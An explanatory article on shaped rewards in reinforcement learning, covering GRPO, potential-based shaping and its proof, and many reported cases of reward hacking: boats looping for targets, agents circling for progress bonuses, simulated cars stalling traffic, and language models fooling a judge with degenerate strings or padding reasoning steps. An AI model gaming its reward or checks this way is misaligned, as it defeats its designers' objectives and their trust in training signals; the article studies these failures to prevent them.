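# Fine-grained shaped rewards and whether they match the objectives they stand for

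## Rewards, objectives and what it means for them to agree

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives numerical scores, called rewards, for what it does, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. A designer can give the reward once, when the system reaches the goal, or in smaller amounts along the way, such as for moving closer to the goal, for a sound line in a proof, or for each item on a checklist that an answer satisfies. Designers give smaller rewards mostly because learning from a single final score is slow. But the smaller rewards also change the quantity that training increases, and a system can become very good at collecting them without doing what the designer intended.

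### States, policies and returns

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step an agent (the system that learns) is in some state, picks an action, lands in a new state and receives a reward. "Markov" means that the current state and action fix the probabilities of what comes next, so the earlier history adds nothing. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the total reward collected over it:

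$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 1$ the return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper of the same name by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, shows a short track of states with a goal at one end. We can adapt this track into a corridor with positions 0 to 4. The agent starts at 0 and moves one position at a time, toward the goal or away from it. Each move gives a reward of $-1$, and reaching position 4 adds 100 and ends the episode. The episode also ends after 1,000 moves if the agent hasn't reached the goal. Rewards are not discounted. Walking straight to the goal takes four moves and returns $100 - 4 = 96$, the highest possible return.

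The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. For an agent that always walks toward the goal, position 0 has a value of 96 and position 3 a value of 99. The advantage of an action is how much its expected return exceeds the policy's average in that state. At position 2, which has a value of 98, stepping back gives a reward of −1 and leads to position 1, which has a value of 97. The expected return is therefore 96, and the advantage of stepping back is −2. (Strictly, the state should also include the number of moves left, but an agent that walks straight to the goal never comes near the limit.) Many learning algorithms work by estimating advantages and making actions with positive advantages more likely.

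### Sparse rewards and the credit-assignment problem

A sparse reward comes rarely, typically once at the end of an episode, while a dense reward comes at many or all steps. A sparse reward would cause no problem in a corridor this short, since an agent moving at random reaches position 4 after 16 moves on average. If the goal were at position 100, the average would be 10,000 moves, ten times the limit. Most episodes would then end without a reward, giving the agent nothing to learn from.

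Even when the reward arrives, the training algorithm has to work out which of the many earlier actions deserve credit for it. This is the credit-assignment problem, and it is severe for language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward for a correct answer comes after the last token. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem, gives the length of a solution as about 500 tokens for an easy school-mathematics question and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for a hard competition problem. When a model works as an agent, calling tools over dozens of turns, an episode routinely passes 100,000 tokens and may still have only one reward.

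A common way of training on that one reward is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, a checker scores each, and every answer gets an advantage relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. The Chinese lab DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question to train the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). If 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

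In its basic form, GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage. If a solution sets a problem up correctly but makes a mistake in its last line, the good steps therefore lose credit along with the bad one, as Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* If a solution makes several mistakes and then reaches the right answer by luck, GRPO reinforces the mistakes too. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a denser version, in which a process reward model, a trained model that scores each step of a solution, supplies a reward at the end of every step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores from that point on.

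### What can count as the objective

Judging whether a reward agrees with the objective requires knowing what the objective is. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates the task a designer has in mind from the learning signal that conveys it to the agent, and treats reward as one such signal. The task exists before any reward does, and the designer may know far more about it than the agent ever observes.

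In practice, people often treat a final success check as the objective. For *DeepSeek-R1*, this meant comparing the model's final answer in mathematics with a known one and running its programs against test cases. Such checks are exact and easy to run, but they can be looser than the designer wanted. Singh and colleagues' default checker credited the model's boxed answer or, if there was none, the last number in the text. Over training, models gradually stopped boxing their answers. A strict checker that credited only boxed answers removed this drift without reducing accuracy.

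For work with no single right answer, the objective may be a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge (often another language model) applies to each response. A rubric, like a check, can leave out something that matters. Both stand for the designer's intent, which is hard to write down in full. For example, it is hard to decide how large a penalty a household robot should get for scuffing a wall compared with dropping a clean fork. A reward may match the check perfectly and miss the intent, so the claim that "the reward agrees with the objective" is incomplete unless it specifies which objective. In the corridor, the objective is by definition the original reward, which gives 100 for arriving and subtracts 1 per move.

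There are also tasks that no reward can express exactly if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel and colleagues give a small example with two states and two actions in each, which makes four policies. Suppose the designer is equally happy with any policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. If the three acceptable policies are all optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the forbidden policy is optimal too. In this example, a reward can meet the weaker requirement that the three acceptable policies beat the forbidden one by some margin. But Abel and colleagues prove that whether tasks are specified as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of whole trajectories, there are some that no such reward can express.

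### Four senses of agreement

A shaping reward is an extra reward meant to guide learning. Suppose the corridor has one that, following Klassen's example, gives the agent 3 for every move toward the goal and nothing for a move away. Walking straight now scores $96 + 4 \times 3 = 108$. But a step back followed by a step forward loses 2 for the moves and gains 3 from the shaping reward, a net gain of 1. The best plan is therefore to go back and forth until the limit is near and reach the goal on move 1,000. That takes 502 moves toward the goal and 498 away, and scores $100 - 1000 + 3 \times 502 = 606$. Under the original reward, this policy scores −900, compared with 96 for walking straight.

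The reward that training actually optimises is a proxy for the objective, and raising the proxy while doing worse, or no better, on the objective is reward hacking. The shuttling agent is about as clear a case as one could ask for. Whether a less blatant reward "agrees" with its objective depends on which of these is meant:

1. *Same best policy.* The policies that are optimal under the shaped reward are exactly those that are optimal under the objective.
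2. *Same ranking.* For any two policies, the shaped reward and the objective give the same verdict on which is better, or on whether they tie.
3. *Little loss after training.* The policy that comes out of real training, with limited data and compute and an imperfect algorithm, does nearly as well on the objective as the best one would.
4. *Same aim.* What the trained system pursues, including in situations that training never covered, is the objective.

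Rewards that rank all policies the same way also share a best policy, but sharing a best policy doesn't guarantee the same ranking. For example, a corridor reward could give 1 for arriving in exactly four moves and 0 for anything else. Walking straight would still be the only best policy, but an agent that arrives in six moves would tie with one that never arrives, although their true returns are 94 and −1,000. Abel and colleagues make the same objection to defining a task by its optimal policy. In a grid with a goal and a fire, such a definition doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

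How a reward ranks suboptimal policies would matter little if training always found the best one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, do not assume that it does, and they call two rewards equivalent when they order a set of policies identically. Reinforcement learning often settles on a suboptimal policy, and a better optimiser can later bring a sudden change in behaviour. If training stops partway, the resulting policy depends on how the reward ranks the mediocre ones.

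Training can also turn out better than the theory of optimal policies suggests. Suppose a programmer runs the learning algorithm on the corridor with a discount of 0.9, a common choice, although the objective has no discount. At position 3, stepping to the goal yields 102 at once. Taking one detour first yields $-1 + 0.9 \times 2 + 0.81 \times 102$, or about 83. The learner therefore walks straight to the goal and loses nothing, even though the bonus has changed the best undiscounted policy. This good result is in a sense luck, and a programmer who later raised the discount close enough to 1 would lose it.

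A dense reward can also lower accuracy even when its updates point in roughly the right direction. Singh and colleagues tested one that samples continuations from several points in a solution and credits each segment with the change in the fraction that end correctly, so it rewards whatever raises the chance of success. In one set of experiments with a small model, they isolated the part of the reward's update that simply reweighting whole answers could not reproduce. This part pointed in much the same direction as an independent estimate of the gradient of accuracy. But when they gave the dense term a high weight, accuracy ended 12.4 points below that of training on final answers alone, and the directions still matched while accuracy collapsed. They suspect over-optimisation.

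With a different training recipe, the dense reward led by 1.5 points after equal numbers of updates. But the sampled continuations consumed 91% of all generated tokens, so an equal token budget allowed 50 updates with the dense reward and 584 without it, and the dense reward finished 14.3 points behind. Most of these models had 4 billion parameters or fewer. The size of the gap may differ in larger models, but the comparison will surely still depend on whether updates or tokens are held equal.

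Agreement in aim is different again, because good behaviour during training cannot establish it. An agent that walks straight down the corridor may have learned either to reach the goal or to go right. Both rules earn a return of 96 in that corridor, so even an accurate reward cannot distinguish them there. If the goal is moved to the left end, only the first rule still works.

### Two expectations about finer rewards

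People who work on these systems hold two opposed expectations, and sometimes the same person holds both. The first is that finer feedback carries more information about what the designer wants. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that learning from final answers is like "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long stretch of work yields one number, which the algorithm then spreads over everything the model did. Partial credit can separate a near miss from nonsense and a sound derivation from a lucky guess, which a final check cannot, and it gives the learner a signal to improve on when every attempt fails. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) adopts this view as a working hypothesis, with a mathematics reward that gives partial credit for finding any of five key components of the reference solution.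 *DeepSeekMath* offers some older evidence for it, since a model of 1.3 billion parameters did better when trained by GRPO with step scores than with outcome scores.

The other expectation is that every added term gives the model one more thing to exploit. Karpathy went on to describe a training run in which a language model acted as judge and the scores suddenly became perfect. The solutions had degenerated into strings like "dhdhdhdh", which the judge gave full marks. Karpathy guessed that one can train against such a judge for perhaps 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000. DeepSeek's engineers seem to have reached a similar view. A year after *DeepSeekMath*, they kept learned reward models out of the reasoning part of *DeepSeek-R1* because they judged that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training and take a lot of resources to retrain. They did use learned rewards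 for general requests, which have no exact check, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage.

That decision is weaker evidence against fine-grained rewards than it may seem. It covered learned models that score final outcomes as well as those that score steps, so the worry was about learned scorers in general. The corridor bonus, by contrast, involves no learned scorer and measures movement toward the goal without error. It still makes shuttling the best policy, because it rewards each move forward and subtracts nothing when the agent retreats.

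## Progress bonuses that change what is optimal

An early attempt to speed up learning with extra rewards had the same problem as the corridor bonus. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they say they first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal without punishing it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

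Suppose the bonus is proportional to the distance gained towards a goal 1,000 metres away. Each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius earns the bonus for 40 metres, so 25 laps earn as much as riding to the goal, and every further lap adds more.

Riding back and forth in long straight lines would probably have exploited the bonus better than circling. Under the same assumption, it would earn half as much per metre as riding straight at the goal, while circling earns about a third as much. Circles may simply have been easier to find for an agent that was still learning to balance. The bonus gave high returns to many policies that never reach the goal, and the agent learned one of them.

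### Bonuses that an agent can collect again

OpenAI's blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known case of this kind, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game gives no direct reward for getting around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

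DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. This is slightly loose, because a shaping reward is added to an existing reward, and here there was no reward for finishing. OpenAI's researchers had used the game's own score as the reward and assumed that it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. But the mechanism is the same as with the bicycle, because the targets come back and the agent can earn the same reward repeatedly without getting any further. If each target stayed down once hit, the agent would have to move on to find more.

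*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) notes similar loops in the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist in its review of earlier cases. A language model that earns a score for each reasoning step can likewise pad its solution with extra steps.

Language models also make this mistake when they design rewards. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for small grid worlds. In one, DoorKey, an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One of Haiku's rewards added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to collect a high reward by walking in circles, and it reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

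### Bonuses that make it pay to finish late

A bonus can also reward an agent for staying where it is. Another of Haiku's rewards for DoorKey gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step on which the agent had the key and the door was still shut. An agent that opens the door at once earns about 0.45 in bonuses, while one that waits 100 steps first earns about 1.45 and can still go on to the goal. Discounting limits the gain from waiting. With the discount factor of 0.99 per step that Wang and colleagues used, the per-step bonus adds up to only 1 even if the agent holds the key forever.

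After a short training run with this reward, the agent succeeded in 29% of episodes. Haiku then removed the holding bonus and added a bonus for reaching new ground, and success rose to 67%. Because Haiku made both changes at once, the increase can't be attributed to the removal alone.

Pan and colleagues trained agents to play Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies. They rewarded the agents for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. This mostly worked because agents that survived longer also passed more checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the simulation keeps running, which let them collect the survival reward without moving.

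A robot arm shows that an agent can get stuck on a bonus even when the best policy is still the intended one. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Their final reward has the following parts, which the arm earns at every step:

| Stage | Reward per step |
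|---|---|
| Fingers approach the first brick | up to 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Held brick approaches the stacking position | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

While these terms were being designed, one arm would not stack the bricks, because letting go of the brick ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Yet with the final weights, holding on is clearly worse than stacking. In a 150-step episode, an arm that lifts the brick at step 30 and never lets go earns at most $120 \times 0.5 = 60$ from then on. If it instead stacks the brick at step 60, it earns at least $30 \times 0.25 + 90 = 97.5$ over the same steps. So if the weights were similar when the failure occurred, the reward still had the right optimum. The problem was that a clumsy attempt at stacking immediately ends the grasping reward, and the learner has to make many such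 attempts before one succeeds.

### Subgoals that an agent can reach without the goal

Popov and colleagues rewarded lifting because they reasoned that the brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it. They once computed the height from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. If that point was on the underside, for example, turning the brick upside down would raise the point by the brick's height without the arm grasping the brick.

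In another failed version, the arm lifted the brick, but with a grip that made stacking impossible. The measurements were correct, but the subgoal "the brick is in the air" didn't include the kind of grip needed for the next stage. A designer can easily miss this because people take "pick it up" to mean picking it up in a usable way.

Two measures that sound interchangeable can also favour different behaviour. Pan and colleagues simulated a motorway on which the learned policy controlled some of the cars and a model of human driving controlled the rest. The true reward favoured short average journey times, and the proxy favoured high average speed. Policies with small neural networks learned to merge from the slip road, which slowed the other cars a little. Policies with larger networks stopped the cars they controlled on the slip road. The more numerous cars on the motorway then did not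 have to brake, so average speed rose. Average journey time also rose, because the cars on the slip road were stuck.

### Terms with the wrong weights

Even if a designer includes the right terms, their relative weights may be wrong, which matters if the terms conflict. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model on school mathematics with a basic reward that gives up to 5 points for correct formatting. An exactly right answer adds 3 points, and a clearly wrong one subtracts 1.5, so a well-formatted answer earns 8 points if it is exactly right and 3.5 if it is clearly wrong. An answer with none of the required formatting tags scores −6.5, even if it is right. The weights heavily favour formatting, but a correct answer can also be well formatted, so the best policy is still to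 do both.

Lane changes are different, because a car can gain time by weaving between lanes. When Pan and colleagues penalised lane changes too lightly in their traffic simulation, the true reward fell as they made the neural network larger.

This was one of nine deliberately flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues tested across traffic control, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and Riverraid. Five of the nine led to policies with low true reward. These included only one of the four rewards with wrong weights, but four of the five that left out a cost, replaced one quantity with another or measured a quantity on only part of the road. The sample is small, so this is only weak evidence that designers should worry more about missing or substituted terms than about imperfect weights. Because the flaws were deliberate, the results also don't show how often rewards fail in practice.

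One of the supposedly harmless cases was a Riverraid reward that penalised jerky movement too lightly. It caused no trouble as the network grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward first rose and then fell.

One of the five failures is debatable. In the blood-sugar simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive overall. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure from the standpoint of a patient who cannot afford the insulin, but many doctors would presumably consider health risk the better objective.

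The most worrying result is that more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. Pan and colleagues varied the size of the network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the task. They also tried longer training, finer control over actions and more accurate observations. In four of the five failures, the policy suddenly switched to a different kind of behaviour once the network passed a certain size, as with the cars that stopped merging.

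Agents can exploit a proxy even when it is correlated with the true reward, as they did in most of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined. The correlation was also higher early in training than later, so a designer who checks a reward only on weak policies can overestimate how well it will track the true reward as training continues.

### How designers arrive at such rewards

Designers usually develop a reward by trial and error, training an agent and adjusting the reward's terms until the agent behaves well. Published rewards can still be flawed after this process. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), W. Bradley Knox and colleagues applied eight simple checks to published rewards for automated driving and found flaws in nearly all of them.

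One of their checks compares outcomes that anyone can rank. For example, leaving a car parked is better than driving it partway and crashing. But if a reward gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 100 for a crash, a car that crashes after 150 metres earns 50 points, while a parked car earns none. The reward ranks the crash above staying parked, even though each term has the right sign.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Serena Booth and colleagues (2023) watched experts design rewards. The experts tended to judge how good each action was in each state separately, but a learning algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over an episode, which can favour quite different behaviour. The bicycle reward fits this pattern. Each metre towards the goal is good, but a reward that adds up those metres and ignores the metres ridden away from the goal favours riding in circles.

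Booth and colleagues also found that designers who tune a reward by trial and error can overfit it to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works badly with others. This is hard to avoid because designers always test a reward with a particular learner. In the corridor, the flawed bonus worked as long as the learner used a discount of 0.9. In the merging task, a designer who had tried only small networks would have seen nothing wrong with rewarding average speed.

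### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do the trial and error of reward design. In Eureka, a system from 2024, GPT-4 wrote reward functions for robot control as code. The system tested hundreds of candidates in simulation and evolved new ones from the best. Ahmadi and colleagues note that its rewards often matched those of human experts. However, Eureka searches for whatever scores well and gives limited insight into why the other candidates fail.

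Wang and colleagues looked at the failures more closely. They compared training with no bonus, with a reward that Haiku wrote in one attempt, with a reward that it could revise up to three times after seeing the results of short training runs, and with a reward that people wrote and tuned. These are average success rates from ten runs, over the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes:

| Task | No bonus | One attempt | Revised | Human-written |
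|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8×8 grid) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The bonuses helped a lot in the first three tasks, which have several subgoals in sequence. In LavaGap and FourRooms, where an agent without bonuses already succeeds fairly often, none of the added rewards did better than having no bonus.

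Single attempts at DoorKey averaged 58.3% success, with a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across ten different reward functions. Some rewards worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training ten times with one reward function, the standard deviation was 0.3 points, so nearly all the variation came from which reward function Haiku wrote.

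Good advice at the start removes much of this luck. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the models a full description of the environment and told them to avoid bonuses that accumulate and to prefer milestones rewarded only once. Haiku's first attempts at DoorKey then averaged 79.2%, and those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, averaged 99.5%. Once the models had this advice, revising the reward brought no statistically reliable gain for any of the three models on either task tested.

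The revision loop also depends on recognising a bad reward. Wang and colleagues raised a warning whenever the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. This catches an agent that walks in circles, but it gives false alarms. Tasks such as making a simulated robot run have no yes-or-no success signal, so the recorded success rate was always zero and the warning appeared every time. Haiku responded by removing terms that had been helping. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, training on the revised reward reached a return of 525, whereas training for longer on the standard reward reached 882.

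Ahmadi and colleagues extended the search to the mathematics task. The language model Kimi K2 wrote 50 extra rewards over five rounds, and the researchers showed it a ranking of the earlier ones before each new round. The best combination raised the trained model's F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, from 0.609 with the basic reward to 0.795. When they instead added five rewards drawn at random, the score fell to 0.047. That is a single draw, but it shows how much damage plausible-looking rewards can do without selection. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because they ranked the rewards on the same test questions they used to report the result. If so, the rewards were overfitted to a set of questions, much as Booth and colleagues describe rewards being overfitted to a learning algorithm.

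### Why designers use bonuses anyway, and what makes them work

These failures are not the usual result of progress bonuses. Most successful robot learning relies on hand-made bonuses, and without them the agent often learns nothing on tasks with several stages. When Popov and colleagues rewarded a robot arm only for a finished stack of bricks, it made no progress. With an added bonus for grasping, it slowly learned to grasp. A further bonus for reaching the brick made this much faster, but the arm learned to stack only with the full set of reward terms, including one for carrying the brick towards the stacking position. The trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

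Such successes differ from the failures partly in tuning and partly in whether someone watched what the agent did. The return alone can't show the problem, because an agent that circles to collect progress bonuses may earn more than one that finishes the task. It helps to record success separately from the reward and to look at the episodes.

Detecting bad policies automatically is harder. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a policy that people had already approved. Random guessing would rank a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 50% of the time, and every detector they tested scored below 60% on at least one task.

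Paying each bonus only once is a simpler precaution, and one whose effect is easy to calculate. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy on the objective, and let $B$ be the sum of all the bonuses, each positive and available once per episode. The bonuses then add some amount $b(\pi)$ between 0 and $B$ to the return of any policy. If $\pi'$ is the best policy with the bonuses and $\pi^*$ the best without them, then

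$$J(\pi') \ge J(\pi^*) + b(\pi^*) - b(\pi') \ge J(\pi^*) - B.$$

The best policy under the shaped reward therefore loses at most $B$ on the objective. With bonuses of 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for the door, $B$ is 0.45, however long the episode lasts. A bonus of 0.02 per step has no such limit and adds up to 2 after 100 steps and 20 after 1,000.

A bonus given only once can still change which policy is best. If the door is already open, for example, a bonus for picking up the key may make a pointless detour optimal. The limit also applies only to the best policy, and training may produce a worse one. The reward depends on which bonuses the agent has already collected, so the state must record them for the problem to remain a Markov decision process.

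Some designers can avoid bonuses by changing where the agent starts. Popov and colleagues began each training episode at a random point along a successful attempt, so the arm sometimes started with the brick in its grip or close to the stacking position. Rewarding only the finished stack was then enough. The arm learned the task within 1 million steps, whereas learning it from scratch with the full set of bonuses took up to 10 million. But the successful attempts came from a controller that could already do the task. A designer without one has to get them from a human demonstrator or train an agent some other way.

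## Potential-based shaping and the conditions of its guarantee

An obvious way to repair the corridor bonus is to charge the agent 3 for each retreat, so that stepping back and then forward earns no bonus. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell turned this idea into a general method, potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state a number, its potential $\Phi(s)$, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it gets the original reward plus

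$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Adding the shaping reward $F$ doesn't change which policies are best or how policies rank, whatever potential the designer chooses. One-time bonuses don't guarantee either of these properties. But the guarantee for potential-based shaping has conditions that are easy to break in practice, and an agent with limited training may still end up with a bad policy.

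### The theorem and its proof

Consider an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The agent collects a state's potential when it arrives there and pays it back when it leaves. Discounting doesn't disturb this. On its first move the agent collects $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. On its second it pays back $\Phi(s_1)$, but rewards on the second move count for only $\gamma$ times as much. Everything between the start and the end cancels:

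$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

This sum telescopes, so only its first and last terms remain. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The agent doesn't control where it starts, so the returns of all policies shift by the same amount. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero by itself, as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

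The proof that Klassen presents uses the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the value of what follows. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Then

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation:

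$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a,s')+\underbrace{\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)}_{F(s,s')}+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\Big].$$

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with $Q^*-\Phi$ as its solution. The solution is unique, so the optimal action values under shaping are $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Every action in a state loses the same $\Phi(s)$, and the best action stays the best. Replacing the maximum with an average over the actions of some policy $\pi$ gives the same shift for that policy:

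$$V^{\pi}_{\text{shaped}}(s)=V^{\pi}(s)-\Phi(s).$$

A policy that comes within 1 of the best shaped return therefore also comes within 1 of the best original return.

The corridor can be repaired with a potential of three times the position, so that positions 0 to 3 have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. The potential is zero when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. An agent that walks straight to the goal now gets shaping rewards of 3, 3, 3 and −9, which add up to zero.

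| Policy | Original reward | Bonus of 3 per forward move | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 96 | 108 | 96 |
| Go back and forth, arrive on move 1,000 | −900 | 606 | −900 |
| Go back and forth between 0 and 1 until time runs out | −1,000 | 500 | −1,000 |

The shaped returns equal the original ones because the starting position has a potential of zero. If the agent started at position 2, every return would be 6 lower. The same cancellation removes the gain from riding a bicycle in circles, since each lap ends where it began.

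With discounting, a loop can still earn shaping rewards. Suppose the potential is −10 everywhere except at the goal, where it is zero, and the discount is 0.9. An agent that stands still gets $0.9 \times (-10) + 10 = 1$ on every step, which looks like a bonus for waiting. But waiting forever earns a discounted total of 10, the same as the agent would get at once by stepping into the goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the theory, therefore corrects the common claim that cycles earn no shaping reward. Cycles can earn it, but no policy can raise its total return by looping.

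The guarantee is relative to the designer's original reward. If OpenAI's researchers had added potential-based shaping to the score in CoastRunners, the agent would have had the same incentive to circle in the lagoon.

### Why other bonuses require knowledge of the task

The theorem also has a converse. If a shaping reward is not potential-based, it makes a worse policy optimal for some combination of transition probabilities and original rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell write that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, any other transformation may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the underlying decision process.

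Other bonuses can still preserve the best policy in a particular environment. In the corridor, a bonus of 1 for each forward move does so, although it isn't potential-based. A step back and a step forward incur a total penalty of 2 and earn a bonus of only 1, so the agent should still walk straight to the goal. The designer can work this out from the penalty of 1 per move. If the penalty were 0.1 per move, the same detour would lose 0.2 and earn 1, so the agent would gain by going back and forth. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

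### What makes a good potential

All potentials preserve the best policy, but some make it far easier to find. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, $\Phi(s)=V^*(s)$. In the corridor, the potentials of positions 0 to 3 are then 96, 97, 98 and 99. Moving from position 0 to position 1 gives a shaped reward of $-1+97-96=0$, and the last move gives $-1+100+0-99=0$. Stepping back from position 2 gives $-1+97-98=-2$, which is the advantage of that action. Every mistake immediately gets a negative reward, so the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead.

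A designer who knew the optimal values wouldn't need to train the agent. *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that one could move to the neighbouring state with the highest value. In practice, the potential therefore has to be an estimate of those values.

Ng, Harada and Russell tested two such estimates. The first was for a square grid in which the agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. Each move costs 1 and goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8. Otherwise, the direction is random. Since each attempt brings the agent roughly 0.8 squares closer, they set

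$$\Phi_0(s)=-\frac{\text{distance to the goal}}{0.8},$$

where the distance counts horizontal and vertical steps. They also tried half this potential, which underestimates the cost of the journey everywhere.

In the second task, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the state recorded how many it had collected. The potential was $-t(5-n-0.5)/5$, where $t$ is the estimated number of steps for the whole journey and $n$ is the number of flags collected. After two flags, for example, this assumes that half of the journey is left. Ng, Harada and Russell compared this potential with a more carefully tuned estimate and with no shaping, and they report that potentials based on distance and subgoals can substantially reduce learning time.

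These tasks suit the method well because a designer can easily estimate the remaining distance on an open grid. It is much harder to estimate how close a robot is to a usable grip, or how close a half-written proof is to being complete.

### The discount and the end of the episode

The cancellation works only if $F$ uses the same discount as the learner. Suppose a programmer leaves the discount out of the shaping reward and uses $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. This equals

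$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+(1-\gamma)\Phi(s').$$

The part in square brackets is harmless. The remainder is a bonus on every step for being in a state with a high potential, much like the reward for holding the key in DoorKey. With a discount of 0.99, this bonus is 1% of the potential, but a state with a potential of 500 would still add 5 to the reward for each step the agent spends there.

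A less obvious problem can arise when an episode ends in a state with nonzero potential. Suppose an agent in a state with zero potential can choose between two exits that end the episode, and there is no discounting. Exit A gives a reward of 10 and has a potential of 0. Exit B gives a reward of 5 and has a potential of 8. The agent should take exit A, but with the shaping reward B is worth $5+8=13$ and A only 10. Because the episode ends at the exit, no later step subtracts B's potential. Setting the potential of both exits to zero restores the original choice.

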